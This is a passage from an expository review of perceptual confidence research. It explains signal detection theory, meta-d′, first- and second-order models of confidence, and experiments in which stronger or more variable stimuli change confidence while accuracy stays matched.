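# Dissociations between perceptual confidence and evidence strength, and which of the experiments can be run on neural networks

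## Confidence, evidence and accuracy in perception

Perceptual confidence is how sure a person is that their judgement about something they have seen, heard or felt is right. Psychologists usually measure it by asking for a rating just after the judgement, though some let people bet on their answers or skip trials. Confidence generally rises and falls with accuracy. For example, people judge a picture more accurately and feel surer when its contrast is increased, and both accuracy and confidence fall when visual noise is added.

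Confidence is hard to study because it usually rises and falls with accuracy, as nearly every theory of how the brain computes it predicts. Data that show this pattern therefore rule out very few theories, so researchers look for exceptions. In the review *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev (2026) defines a confidence-accuracy dissociation as a case in which one condition leads to higher confidence than another but equal or lower accuracy. By Rahnev's count, well over 50 studies of perception have reported one in the past 15 years, although the effects are often moderate in size. Experimenters have produced these dissociations by strengthening the evidence for both possible answers at once, shifting people's attention, or stimulating the brain. Blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex answer correctly about things they report not seeing,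 raises similar questions. Some of the experiments can also be run on artificial neural networks, where the experimenter can read internal quantities that are hidden in a person.

A dissociation between confidence and evidence strength may show only that confidence depends on something inside the observer and not directly on the stimulus. Or it may show that the observer has a separate process for evaluating its own decisions, which is a much stronger conclusion. Distinguishing the two requires only a little theory, most of which can be explained using a single trial of an ordinary experiment.

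### One trial, from stimulus to rating

A participant watches a cloud of dots for a fraction of a second. Most of the dots move at random, but some drift together, either left or right. The participant presses a key to report the direction, then rates their confidence as low or high. The experimenter controls the proportion of dots that drift together, called the motion coherence. In this task, coherence is the stimulus strength, which is the amount of evidence in the display.

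Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, reduces what happens between display and key press to one number, x, called the internal evidence or decision variable. Positive values favour "right" and negative ones "left". Nerve cells are noisy, so x varies from trial to trial even when the display is the same. The theory treats x as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on +μ for rightward motion and −μ for leftward motion. Stronger stimuli have a larger μ.

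The participant answers "right" when x lies above a cutoff, the criterion, which is zero for someone with no preference between the two keys. Confidence reports depend on further cutoffs on the same axis. Suppose the participant reports high confidence when x is more than 1.5 from zero in either direction. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a rightward display might produce x = 1.7 on one trial, and so a confident "right". Internal noise alone could make the same display produce x = −0.2 on another trial, and so an unconfident "left".

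How sure ought the participant to be? Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence*, define confidence as the probability that the chosen option is correct, given the evidence that went into the choice. If left and right are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

ln [P(right | x) / P(left | x)] = 2μx / σ²

so that x = 1.7 warrants 85% confidence in "right", and x = −0.2 warrants 55% confidence in "left". The formula contains μ and σ as well as x. A participant who has the wrong idea of how noisy their own evidence is will attach the wrong confidence to it, and may still make exactly the same choices.

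### Measuring sensitivity, bias and meta-d′

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two bell curves divided by their standard deviation:

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means. Nobody can see these curves in a person, but the answers are enough to estimate d′. Let H be the proportion of rightward trials on which the participant answers "right", and F the proportion of leftward trials on which they wrongly do so. Let z convert a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. Then

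d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the position of the criterion, in standard deviations from the midpoint. A participant with H = 69% and F = 31% has d′ = 1 and c = 0. Someone more inclined to press "right" might have H = 84% and F = 50%. Their d′ is still 1, but c is now −0.5. Separating the two matters because a leaning towards one key changes the percentage correct without any change in how well the person sees.

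Confidence ratings have their own sensitivity and bias. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use "metacognitive bias" for a general tendency to give high ratings and "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The measurements start from H₂, the share of correct answers that get high confidence, and F₂, the share of errors that do. The formula for d′ does not suit these proportions because it assumes two bell curves of equal width. The criterion divides each curve in two, so the evidence on correct trials and on error trials does not have that shape.

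Meta-d′ works backwards instead. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose ratings use all the evidence behind the choice and add no noise, would need in order to produce the participant's ratings. In the simplest case the criterion is at zero and the confidence cutoffs lie k standard deviations to either side. With Φ(a) for the probability that a standard bell curve falls below a, an ideal observer of sensitivity D has

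H₂ = Φ(D/2 − k) / Φ(D/2)

F₂ = Φ(−D/2 − k) / Φ(−D/2)

and meta-d′ is the D for which some k fits both proportions. Take a participant with d′ = 1 who gives high confidence on 40% of correct answers and 24% of errors. An ideal observer with d′ = 1 and the same 40% would give it on only 18% of errors. The participant's ratings look like those of an ideal observer with D = 0.7, so meta-d′ is about 0.7. Fleming and Lau call the ratio meta-d′/d′ metacognitive efficiency, here 70%. The ratio does not reveal its cause: extra noise in the evidence behind the rating lowers it, and so do confidence criteria that wander from trial to trial.

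### Three hypotheses about where confidence comes from

The simplest idea is that people feel surer because the display has high contrast or stays on the screen for longer, whatever their evidence about left and right. In *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022) call rules based on such cues "heuristics" and compare them with rules based on the evidence used in the decision.

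On a first-order account, choice and confidence both come from x. The sign of x determines the answer, and its distance from the criterion determines the confidence rating. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) formalizes this account and contrasts it with a second-order account, in which confidence comes from another internal quantity, y. This quantity overlaps with x but is not identical to it. The system uses y and its own answer, "right" or "left", to infer whether the decision was a good one. Fleming and Daw compare this to rating somebody else's decision. If a colleague watches the same dots and presses "right", you can work out how likely they are to be correct from what you saw and from your rough idea of how good they are at the task.

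Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, draw a related distinction between representations about the world and representations about other representations, for example about how noisy they are. The term "second-order" can mislead here. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* uses it for a model in which the observer estimates its own sensory noise, but by Fleming and Daw's definitions an observer can know σ and still be first-order if the same x drives both the choice and the rating.

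Confidence can diverge from stimulus strength, from accuracy, or from the internal evidence behind the choice, and these dissociations differ greatly in importance.

### Departures from stimulus strength

Any noisy observer's confidence departs from stimulus strength, because it varies even when the stimulus stays the same. If the participant with μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and confidence cutoffs at 1.5 sees the same rightward display repeatedly, they give high confidence on about 18% of trials and low confidence on the rest. The high-confidence answers are right 87% of the time and the others 65%, so the variation in confidence carries information about accuracy.

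This result rules out the idea that confidence depends only on the stimulus, because the stimulus never changed. Confidence might still depend on a noisy impression of the contrast. Ratings would then vary, but they would separate right answers from wrong ones only if the noise in that impression were related to the noise in x. The first-order account explains the result without any additions. Varying ratings for the same stimulus don't imply self-monitoring, just as a bathroom scale can give different readings for the same weight without monitoring itself.

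The same reasoning applies to the folded-X pattern, in which confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors as a task gets easier. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports a typical case with 60 people. From the difficult to the easy condition, average confidence rose from 3.39 to 3.66 on correct answers and fell from 2.74 to 2.68 on errors. A single evidence variable can produce the fall on errors, so the fall need not mean that people partly notice their mistakes.

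When the motion is rightward, an error happens only if noise pushes x below zero. If the stimulus is weak, μ is close to zero, so moderate noise can cause an error, and slightly more can push x far enough for a confident "left". If the stimulus is strong, only rare, large noise pushes x below zero, and noise large enough to push it far below is rarer still. The few errors on easy trials therefore fall mostly just past the criterion, where confidence is low. On correct trials, a stronger stimulus shifts the distribution of x further from zero. With σ = 1, the average distance of x from zero is μ + φ(μ)/Φ(μ) on correct trials and φ(μ)/Φ(−μ) − μ on errors, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

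| Mean evidence μ | Correct answers | Average distance from criterion, correct trials | Average distance from criterion, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The last two columns start together and spread apart when plotted against μ. Fleming and Daw simulated first-order and second-order models and got this pattern from both, so finding it in behaviour does not favour either model. They explain the pattern in the first-order model by a difference in what the experimenter and participant know. The experimenter cannot sort trials by x, so they sort them by stimulus strength, which the participant does not know. If confidence could be plotted against the distance of x from the criterion, correct trials and errors would fall on the same rising line under the first-order model but would still split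 under the second-order model.

Correctly computed confidence also does not always produce the folded X-pattern. The derivation assumes that participants cannot tell how hard each trial is, and so convert distance into confidence in the same way on every trial. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a driver who has to tell a red light from a green one in heavy rain has an impression of the colour and, separately, can see that it is raining hard. In their simulations, observers who had reliable evidence about difficulty, and who calculated confidence correctly from all the available evidence, became more confident on easier trials even when they were wrong. Some neuroscientists had searched for the brain's confidence signals by looking for activity that shows the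 folded X. These results imply that this method could miss a valid confidence signal, and could not establish how the brain had computed the signals it did find.

### Departures from accuracy

Rahnev points out that overconfidence alone is weak evidence about mechanism, because a general bias toward high ratings would explain it. A confidence-accuracy dissociation involves two conditions in the same task, and a constant bias should affect both. Even so, a first-order observer can easily produce such a dissociation.

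Suppose the evidence in condition 1 has means of −0.5 and +0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while in condition 2 the means are −1 and +1 and the standard deviation is 2. The distance between the means and the standard deviation are both twice as large in condition 2, so d′ is 1 in both conditions (1/1 and 2/2). An unbiased observer is right with probability Φ(d′/2), or 69%, in each condition.

Suppose the participant uses the same confidence cutoffs, +1.5 and −1.5, in both conditions. For a rightward stimulus in condition 1, x exceeds +1.5 on 15.9% of trials and falls below −1.5 on 2.3%, so the participant gives high confidence on about 18% of trials. In condition 2 the figures are 40.1% and 10.6%, for a total of about 51%. High confidence is almost three times as common in condition 2, but accuracy is the same. Leftward stimuli give the same totals by symmetry.

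The participant's mistake here is to use the same cutoffs in both conditions, which doesn't involve any second look at the decision. By the formula 2μx/σ², evidence of 1.5 warrants 82% confidence in condition 1 but only 68% in condition 2. For "high confidence" to mean the same thing in both conditions, the participant would have to move the cutoffs out to 3 in condition 2, and the share of high ratings would then return to 18%. Failing to make this adjustment in full is called variance neglect. Rahnev considers it the most promising explanation for most known dissociations, though there are competing explanations.

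Meta-d′ does not reflect this difference in confidence between conditions. In condition 1, the participant gives high confidence on 23% of correct answers and 7% of errors; in condition 2, on 58% and 34%. An ideal observer with D = 1 would produce both pairs of rates by placing its confidence cutoffs differently, so meta-d′ equals 1 in each condition. Ratings can therefore distinguish correct answers from errors as well as the evidence allows within each condition and still be misleading when compared across conditions. Noise in the ratings lowers meta-d′, but it tends to average out over many trials and, as Rahnev notes, does not usually make one condition look more confident than another.

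An early dissociation between confidence and accuracy, possibly the first, came from memory research. In 1981 the psychologist Endel Tulving had people study halves of pictures of outdoor scenes and later pick the studied half from a pair. The wrong option was either the other half of the same picture or the unseen half of a different picture they had also studied. People were about six percentage points more accurate when both options came from the same picture, but they were more confident in their correct answers when the options came from different pictures (described in Hanczakowski, Butowska and colleagues, 2021, *The dissociations of confidence from accuracy in forced-choice recognition judgments*).

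Unequal variance can also explain this, by an argument that Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski present in *Confidence in forced-choice recognition* and that goes back to Clark (1997). The choice depends on the difference in familiarity between the two options. Two halves of one picture draw on the same memory, so their familiarity rises and falls together and the difference varies less. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in both cases, with a standard deviation of 1 for halves of the same picture and 1.5 for halves of different pictures. (These numbers are illustrative, not Tulving's.) Accuracy is then 69% for the same picture and 63% for different pictures, which matches the six-point gap, but the share of trials beyond a fixed cutoff of 1.5 in either direction rises from 18% to 34%.

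This argument does not cover another of Tulving's findings. Accuracy was 19 points higher when the wrong option came from a picture the person had never studied than when it came from a different studied picture, but confidence in correct answers was about the same. Hanczakowski and colleagues take this as a hint that confidence depends on the strength of the chosen option and not on that of the other. Tulving treated the mismatch between accuracy and confidence as a side issue.

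A mismatch between confidence and accuracy therefore rules out none of the three hypotheses. An observer who bases confidence on the stimulus could produce the result in conditions 1 and 2 if the display in condition 2 merely looked stronger.

### Departures from the internal evidence

Confidence that changes while x stays the same, or that favours the opposite direction to the choice, would suggest a second-order process. Fleming and Daw's model shows how this could happen. It draws x and y from a joint normal distribution in which both are centred on the true direction, with separate standard deviations and a correlation ρ. The choice is the sign of x. Confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, given y, the choice, and the system's beliefs about the noise and the correlation.

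A numerical example shows what is peculiar about this. Let the means be −1 and +1, both standard deviations 1, and ρ = 0.6. Suppose the system has answered "right" and y is exactly zero, so that y alone favours neither direction. A first-order observer with evidence of zero would be 50% confident. The second-order observer is 69% confident, because the answer "right" implies that x was positive, and x is usually on the correct side. If y is −1 instead, y favours "left", and the second-order observer's confidence in its answer is only about 34%, which means that by its own estimate the answer is probably wrong.

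A strict first-order observer always chooses the option that x favours, so its confidence in that choice cannot drop below 50% and it can never detect its own errors. Yet people do notice their own errors in simple laboratory tasks, often very quickly. The second-order model detects the most errors when y is precise. As ρ approaches 1, with equal noise in x and y, it turns into the first-order model and detects none.

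Error detection has a simpler explanation, which is that evidence may keep arriving after the key press. In what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, the choice uses x and the rating uses x plus a further sample, so the total can cross zero after the response. This too allows confidence below 50%, with no inference about the decision-maker. A meta-d′ higher than d′, which Fleming and Daw find routinely in real data and reproduce when y is much less noisy than x, indicates that the ratings have information that the choice lacked. That information may also have arrived after the choice.

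Unlike the other models, the second-order model uses a person's answer as evidence. If people do the same, committing to an answer should change their confidence even when they learn nothing more about the stimulus. Fleming and Daw predicted that confidence ratings given after answering would distinguish right from wrong answers better than ratings given before, and would be somewhat lower overall. They then found a published experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. The ratings of people who answered first distinguished right from wrong answers better. They were also lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results give some support to the second-order model, but people who answered first may also have had longer to think, which the postdecisional model would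 need to explain the improvement.

| Finding | Confidence reads the stimulus | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence varies over identical displays and tracks correctness | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Folded-X pattern | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal accuracy, unequal confidence | yes | yes, if criteria do not adjust | yes | yes |
| Less than 50% confidence in one's own answer | no | no | yes | yes |
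| Answering changes confidence, with no new evidence | no | no | no, if no evidence fades | yes |

Confidence can also vary independently of x for reasons that have little to do with evaluating a particular decision. Rahnev's review describes "confidence leak", in which an easier trial makes people more confident on the next one without making them more accurate, even when the next trial is a different task. A shift in the confidence criteria would be enough to produce this effect. In another experiment in the review, Van Marcke and colleagues told randomly chosen participants that they had done better or worse than other people, which changed their later confidence but not their accuracy. One could explain this with a second-order account, in which participants revise a model of their own abilities, and Fleming has argued in later work that people's beliefs about their own cognitive system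 do inform their confidence. The result also fits a first-order account, because an observer who comes to believe that σ is smaller will give higher confidence ratings for the same x while making the same choices.

All of these tests would be easier if researchers could measure x directly. With human participants, they have to infer it from answers and ratings, using models that already assume something about how the two are related.

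## Raising stimulus strength while accuracy stays equal

In Rahnev's review, by far the most common way to separate confidence from accuracy is to strengthen the evidence for both possible answers at once. Suppose most of the drifting dots in the cloud move right and a smaller group moves left. If the experimenter adds dots to both groups, there is more motion to see, but it may be no easier to tell which way most dots are moving. People usually feel more confident anyway. Rahnev calls this an overall-strength manipulation, because it strengthens the stimulus without favouring either answer.

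This experiment has two main versions. In one, the experimenter strengthens the signal and also makes it noisier or more variable. In the other, the display contains two superimposed signals, one for each answer, and the experimenter strengthens both. Keeping accuracy equal is the hard part in both versions.

### Building the experiment

Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016) ran a simple version of this experiment in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*. Fifteen people saw a grating (a patch of stripes) for 33 milliseconds in a field of random black and white pixels. They reported whether it tilted left or right, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. This task suits the purpose because every answer is right or wrong, and changing the contrast adjusts the difficulty in fine steps.

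The experimenters first used a staircase procedure to set the difficulty for each person. They kept the noise at full contrast and made the grating fainter after three correct answers in a row and clearer after each mistake. This procedure settles where the probability p of a correct answer satisfies p³ = ½, which is about 79% correct. The resulting display was the strong stimulus. For the weak stimulus, they halved the contrast of both the grating and the noise, which left the ratio between them unchanged.

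An unchanged ratio does not guarantee unchanged accuracy, because the eye and brain add noise of their own. Suppose the display produces internal evidence with means of −μ and +μ and a standard deviation of s, and the nervous system adds independent noise with standard deviation n. If internal evidence grows in proportion to contrast and the experimenter multiplies every contrast by k, then

d′ = 2kμ / √(k²s² + n²)

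When n is zero, k cancels out and d′ stays the same. But with μ = s = 1 and n = 0.5, halving the contrast lowers d′ from 1.79 to 1.41, so the experimenter has to measure d′ in both conditions. The experimenter also has to mix the two kinds of trial at random so that people cannot prepare differently for each.

Over 320 trials, the people in Samaha's experiment were more confident about the strong stimuli (p = 0.008, where p is now the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference). They gave the weak stimuli more ratings of 1 and fewer of 3. Their d′ did not differ reliably between strong and weak stimuli (p = 0.36). The criterion c also stayed about the same, so the stronger gratings had not made people favour one of the two keys. But people answered the strong stimuli faster, in 877 milliseconds on average compared with 908 for the weak ones.

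### Two gratings in one display

Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, had already built the version with two competing signals. Their display laid a left-tilted and a right-tilted grating over each other, with noise on top, and people reported the tilt of the stronger one. Let R be the contrast of the stronger grating divided by that of the noise, and r the contrast of the weaker grating divided by that of the stronger. The three contrasts always add up to 1, so

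noise = 1 / (1 + R + rR), stronger grating = R / (1 + R + rR), weaker grating = rR / (1 + R + rR)

The experimenters fixed r at either 0.35 or 0.7. For each value, an automatic procedure adjusted R until the participant was right about 84% of the time. A stronger competing grating makes the task harder, so displays with r = 0.7 needed a larger R, and both gratings had more contrast. For example, a participant might need R = 0.5 when r is 0.35 and R = 0.8 when r is 0.7. The gratings would then have contrasts of 0.30 and 0.10 in the weak display, and 0.34 and 0.24 in the strong one.

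Because the total is fixed, the noise contrast in this example has to fall, from 0.60 to 0.42. The strong displays therefore also looked cleaner, and someone who based their confidence on how clean the pattern looked would have produced the expected result without using their evidence about tilt.

In the first experiment, 24 students rated their confidence on a four-point scale, averaging 2.42 for the strong displays and 2.17 for the weak ones. Average d′ was practically the same (p = 0.98). The experiment also included harder trials, on which R was 30% lower. From easy to hard trials, d′ fell by 0.77 with weak displays but only 0.47 with strong ones. Since the averages were equal, d′ must have been about 0.15 lower for strong displays than for weak ones on easy trials, and about 0.15 higher on hard trials. The easy trials are therefore better evidence of a dissociation than the hard ones.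 The effect on confidence did not vary reliably with difficulty.

Odegaard and colleagues (2018) did much the same with displays in which some dots drifted coherently to the left and others to the right. According to Rahnev, people were more confident when both streams were strong than when both were weak, although their accuracy was the same. Several other groups have replicated the result.

Koizumi and Samaha used these stimuli to test whether feeling more confident helps people perform a different task. Koizumi's participants used the gratings as signals to press a key or hold back, and Samaha's had to remember the tilt for seven seconds. Confidence had no clear benefit in either task. In the memory task, d′ for a single grating was 1.32 with strong stimuli and 1.33 with weak ones. However, the difference in confidence had also shrunk, to 2.67 for strong stimuli and 2.62 for weak ones,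 and was no longer reliable. A dissociation found in one task may therefore not carry over to another that uses the same stimuli.

Koizumi's key-press task also shows why experimenters need to check for response bias. People were more inclined to press a key for strong gratings, whichever way the gratings tilted. This general readiness to respond favours neither answer in a left-or-right judgement, but it could be mistaken for a change in perception in a task where one answer means "yes, I saw it".

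### Motion that fluctuates

In an ordinary cloud of moving dots, the motion coherence stays fixed throughout a trial. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) made it fluctuate on half of the trials by drawing a new coherence for every video frame, 75 times a second, from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. A trial with weak rightward motion on average could therefore contain moments of strong rightward motion and moments of leftward motion. Rahnev groups this experiment with those that raise signal and variability together, but it raised only the variability and left the average coherence unchanged.

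Zylberberg and colleagues checked whether their stimuli changed the internal evidence as intended, which most experimenters have to assume. They recorded from 26 single neurons and 21 small clusters of neurons in MT and MST, two motion-sensitive areas of the monkey visual cortex. From these recordings they estimated the difference in activity between neurons that respond most strongly to opposite directions, which they took to be the evidence behind the choice. Volatility left the average difference almost unchanged but made the difference more variable, especially when the motion was weak.

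Three people and a monkey judged the direction of motion, answering whenever they were ready, and all four answered faster when the motion was volatile. In a separate task with displays lasting 200 milliseconds, the same three people gave higher confidence ratings when the motion was volatile. On some trials, a second monkey could take a small, certain reward instead of judging the direction, and it turned down this option more often when the motion was volatile. In both the rating task and the second monkey's task, volatility raised confidence mainly when the motion was weak.

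The volatile displays had the same dots, brightness and average coherence as the steady ones, which makes it harder to argue that people simply rated how strong the display looked. That explanation remains possible for Samaha's gratings, where the strong stimulus had twice the contrast. The result still fits a first-order observer with fixed confidence cutoffs.

### When accuracy only looks equal

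Koizumi and colleagues ran four experiments, and only the first matched accuracy well on average. In the two that used moving dots, the strong displays had twice as many coherent dots and twice as many random dots as the weak displays, and accuracy rose along with confidence.

| Experiment | Stimulus | People tested | Effect of stronger displays on d′ | People kept for the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
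| 1A | Gratings | 24 | No average difference (p = 0.98) | 24 |
| 1B | Moving dots | 19 | Higher (p = 0.014) | 14 (difference now p = 0.21) |
| 2A | Gratings | 19 | No reliable average difference (p = 0.11), but higher on hard trials | 19 |
| 2B | Moving dots | 22 | Higher (p < 0.001) | 14 (difference now p = 0.06) |

In both dot experiments, the experimenters removed the people whose d′ had risen most and analysed the rest. This is a weak way to match d′ because the measurements are noisy. Some of the remaining people had small measured differences only by luck, so the true difference among them was probably larger than the measured one. Removing people also makes any remaining difference harder to detect.

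In Koizumi and colleagues' experiment 2B, stimulus strength affected d′ as much as it affected confidence in experiment 1A, which they counted as a success. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.25 in both cases. The effect on d′ fell short of significance (p = 0.06) largely because that analysis included 14 people, compared with 24 in experiment 1A. They described the remaining d′ values as "similar" because of that p-value, but the effect size suggests the values differed.

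A non-significant test can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to find one. Samaha and colleagues therefore also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.11, so the d′ data were about nine times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one of roughly the size Koizumi had found on hard trials in experiment 2A. That is good evidence against a difference that large, but it does not rule out a much smaller one. Samaha and colleagues had also chosen their sample size to detect the effect on confidence, not to rule out an effect on accuracy.

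Whether two conditions have equal accuracy can also depend on how accuracy is measured. In Little and Clifford (2025), *Effects of perceptual and decisional uncertainty on serial dependence in orientation perception*, 33 people saw a striped patch for 33 milliseconds and turned a bar to match its orientation, so each answer had an error in degrees. The strong patches had twice the contrast of the weak ones, but the noise was also twice as strong. Average confidence on a four-point scale was 3.10 for strong patches and 2.92 for weak ones.

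The median error was 8.65° for strong patches and 8.42° for weak ones, and a Bayes factor of 0.27 favoured no difference. The mean errors were 10.81° and 11.30°, with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 0.76. The estimated guessing rate, from a statistical model that separates guesses from imprecise answers, was higher for weak patches, although the model fitted those data less well. People whose confidence changed more between conditions tended to show a larger change in mean error.

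A few missed patches could explain this pattern, because large errors on a small share of trials raise the mean but hardly move the median. Misses would also lower confidence. For illustration, if people missed an extra 5% of the weak patches and rated those trials 1 instead of 3.1, average confidence would drop by about 0.1, more than half of the observed difference. Little and Clifford used the same contrasts for everyone, taken from the averages in an earlier study. Calibrating the display for each person would have made such misses easier to control.

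Some experimenters match accuracy after the fact by comparing only trials with similar errors. *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals* uses this method for a task in which people judged the direction of moving dots. The analysis sorted answers by size of error into eight bins, each 22.5° wide. Confidence was generally lower for noisier displays, even among answers with similar errors. But a small error can come from good vision or from luck. Random guesses would land in the most accurate bin on one trial in eight. If the noisier displays led to more guessing, their most accurate bin would contain more lucky guesses, and people would be right to feel less sure of those answers.

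Accuracy can also look equal because it is already near chance and has little room to fall. If the internal evidence has a mean of 0.1, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 1.3 lowers accuracy only from 54% to 53%. If the mean is 1, the same extra noise lowers accuracy from 84% to 78%. This floor effect helps to explain why volatility appeared to reduce accuracy so little in Zylberberg's experiment, where it added the most noise to the weakest motion. No individual participant in the self-paced task showed a reliable loss of accuracy, but the researchers found one when they pooled all participants and tasks (p < 0.0005). The result is still a dissociation, because confidence rose while accuracy fell slightly. A small gain in accuracy would have been a bigger problem, because it could have helped explain the rise in confidence.

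At the other end of the scale, an unbiased observer is right 97.7% of the time with a d′ of 4 and 99.4% of the time with a d′ of 5, so a large difference in sensitivity can change accuracy by less than two percentage points. Confidence ratings have a ceiling too. Little and Clifford excluded one participant who had given the top rating on 91% of trials, which left almost no room for a stronger stimulus to raise confidence.

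Two conditions can have the same d′ but different response times. If people reach the same accuracy sooner, the decision was arguably easier, and they may feel more confident for that reason. Rahnev notes that Kiani and colleagues argued in 2014 that decision time itself informs confidence. Samaha's participants were both faster and more confident with strong stimuli, so their d′ alone cannot rule out this explanation. Speed is unlikely to explain every case, though. When Rollwage and colleagues (2020) varied the overall strength of moving-dot stimuli, response times followed accuracy instead of confidence.

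### Experiments with the opposite result

Some experiments that fit the definition of an overall-strength manipulation have lowered confidence. In Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017), *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, 20 people saw eight coloured shapes for 160 milliseconds and judged whether the average colour was more red or more blue. In one condition, the average was close to the red-blue boundary and the shapes were similar in colour. In the other, the average was further from the boundary and the colours varied more. The second condition had both more signal and more variability, much as in the experiments that raise confidence.

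People made fewer errors in the second condition (11.9% against 14.9%) but were less confident, both when they were right and when they were wrong. They were also slower (680 milliseconds against 649). Boldt and colleagues had matched the conditions on response time divided by accuracy, which can be equal even when both speed and accuracy differ. Slowness does not seem to explain the lower confidence, because response times on errors were about the same in the two conditions and confidence on those errors was still lower in the second. The ten participants whose speed differed least between conditions also made fewer errors in the second condition (10.7% against 15.4%) but were less confident.

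According to Rahnev, Desender and colleagues (2018) found the same reversal with colour displays. The lower confidence seems to affect behaviour. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* describes a later experiment that also varied the mean and variability of colour. It reports that people chose to see the display again more often in conditions where they were less confident, even after controlling for accuracy, speed and the colours themselves.

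The reversal also occurs with orientation and motion. Spence, Dux and Arnold (2016), in *Signal Variability Undermines Confidence in Visual Perception*, found that people were less confident about a display's average orientation when its orientations varied more, although accuracy stayed near 70%. In a related motion experiment by the same group, all the dots drifted roughly upwards and people judged whether the average direction leaned left or right. Confidence fell when the directions were more spread out and the average leaned further from vertical, again with accuracy matched.

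People may have seen the variability and treated it as a reason to be less confident. Eight shapes of clearly different colours look like unreliable evidence, and Boldt and colleagues argue that reliability is an especially direct cue to confidence. They conclude that confidence is not simply read from the evidence behind the choice. But people could have responded to the variability without monitoring their own evidence, since mixed colours are a visible property of the display. By contrast, nobody told Zylberberg's participants that the motion would sometimes be volatile, and the difference was subtle.

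Another possible explanation is robust averaging, in which people give less weight to extreme items when they judge an average. A very red shape among purples would then count for less than its colour warrants, and a varied display would produce weaker internal evidence than the experimenter intended. Rahnev reports that later modelling by Boldt and colleagues found that robust averaging alone could not fit the data, and that the model also needed a different amount of noise in the confidence ratings for each condition. Rahnev suggests that the displays with a wider spread in Spence's motion experiment may also have produced less internal evidence for each answer, but calls this speculative.

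The effect of variability on confidence may also depend on signal strength. Boldt and colleagues compare their result with a 2014 experiment by Zylberberg, Roelfsema and Sigman, in which more variable line orientations made people more confident. That experiment mostly used displays whose average orientation was at or near the boundary between the two answers. When there is no real signal, extra variability cannot lower accuracy, but it more often produces evidence that looks strong. When the average clearly favoured one answer, more variability lowered confidence in that experiment too.

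The effect on confidence also differs between people. In *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, de Gardelle and Mamassian (2015) raised the mean and variance of motion directions together while keeping performance matched. Some people were more confident when both were higher and others when both were lower, and these differences were stable a week later. The average over a small group could therefore show higher confidence in either condition, or no difference, depending on who took part.

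None of these explanations covers every result. For example, judging an average does not by itself reverse the effect. Rahnev describes an experiment by Herce Castañón and colleagues (2019) in which people judged the average orientation of several striped patches. At matched accuracy, they were more confident when both the contrast and the variability of orientation were higher.

### What to call the manipulation

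Koizumi and colleagues called the stronger grating "positive evidence" and the weaker one "negative evidence". They based their design on a finding by Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) that confidence seemed to depend only on the evidence for the answer a person had chosen. If that were true, strengthening both signals should make people more confident whichever answer they gave. Researchers came to use "positive evidence" for both this proposed way of computing confidence and the stimuli it inspired. Many also call the rise in confidence the positive-evidence bias.

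Even within that usage, the term has had two meanings. Koizumi's "positive evidence" supports the correct answer, while the 2012 study's supports the chosen answer. The two are the same when the participant is right. But if the right-tilted grating is stronger and the participant answers "left", the positive evidence is the right-tilted grating by the first definition and the left-tilted one by the second.

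Rahnev's main objection is that using the same name for the manipulation and the computation makes an explanation look like part of the result. The positive-evidence computation predicts that confidence will rise when an experimenter strengthens both signals, but so does variance neglect. The name also describes the stimuli poorly, because the manipulation strengthens negative evidence too and "negative-evidence manipulation" would fit equally well. Rahnev proposes keeping "positive evidence" for the computation, and using "overall-strength manipulation" for the stimuli and "overall-strength bias" for their effect on confidence. Separate names would be useful even if the positive-evidence computation turned out to be correct.

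The new term, "overall-strength manipulation", is also imperfect, because the total contrast in Koizumi's displays and the average coherence in Zylberberg's stayed the same. But it doesn't imply that confidence will move in a particular direction, so it can include Boldt's more varied colour displays, which lowered confidence. Under the old name, Boldt's experiment would be one in which more positive evidence made people less confident, the opposite of what the positive-evidence computation predicts.

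## Why stronger stimuli raise confidence

If people knew exactly how noisy their evidence was and rated the probability that they were right, their average confidence would match their average accuracy, so two conditions with equal accuracy would produce equal average confidence. But raising the overall strength of a stimulus usually raises confidence even when accuracy stays the same, and researchers disagree about why. People may ignore some of the evidence when they rate their confidence, misjudge how variable it is, or keep collecting it after they have chosen. They may also be considering more possibilities than the two answers they can choose between.

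These explanations are easier to compare if we represent the evidence for each answer separately. Let L be the internal evidence that a grating tilts left, and R the evidence that it tilts right. The participant answers "right" when R is larger than L, so the decision variable x is R − L.

### Counting only the evidence for the chosen answer

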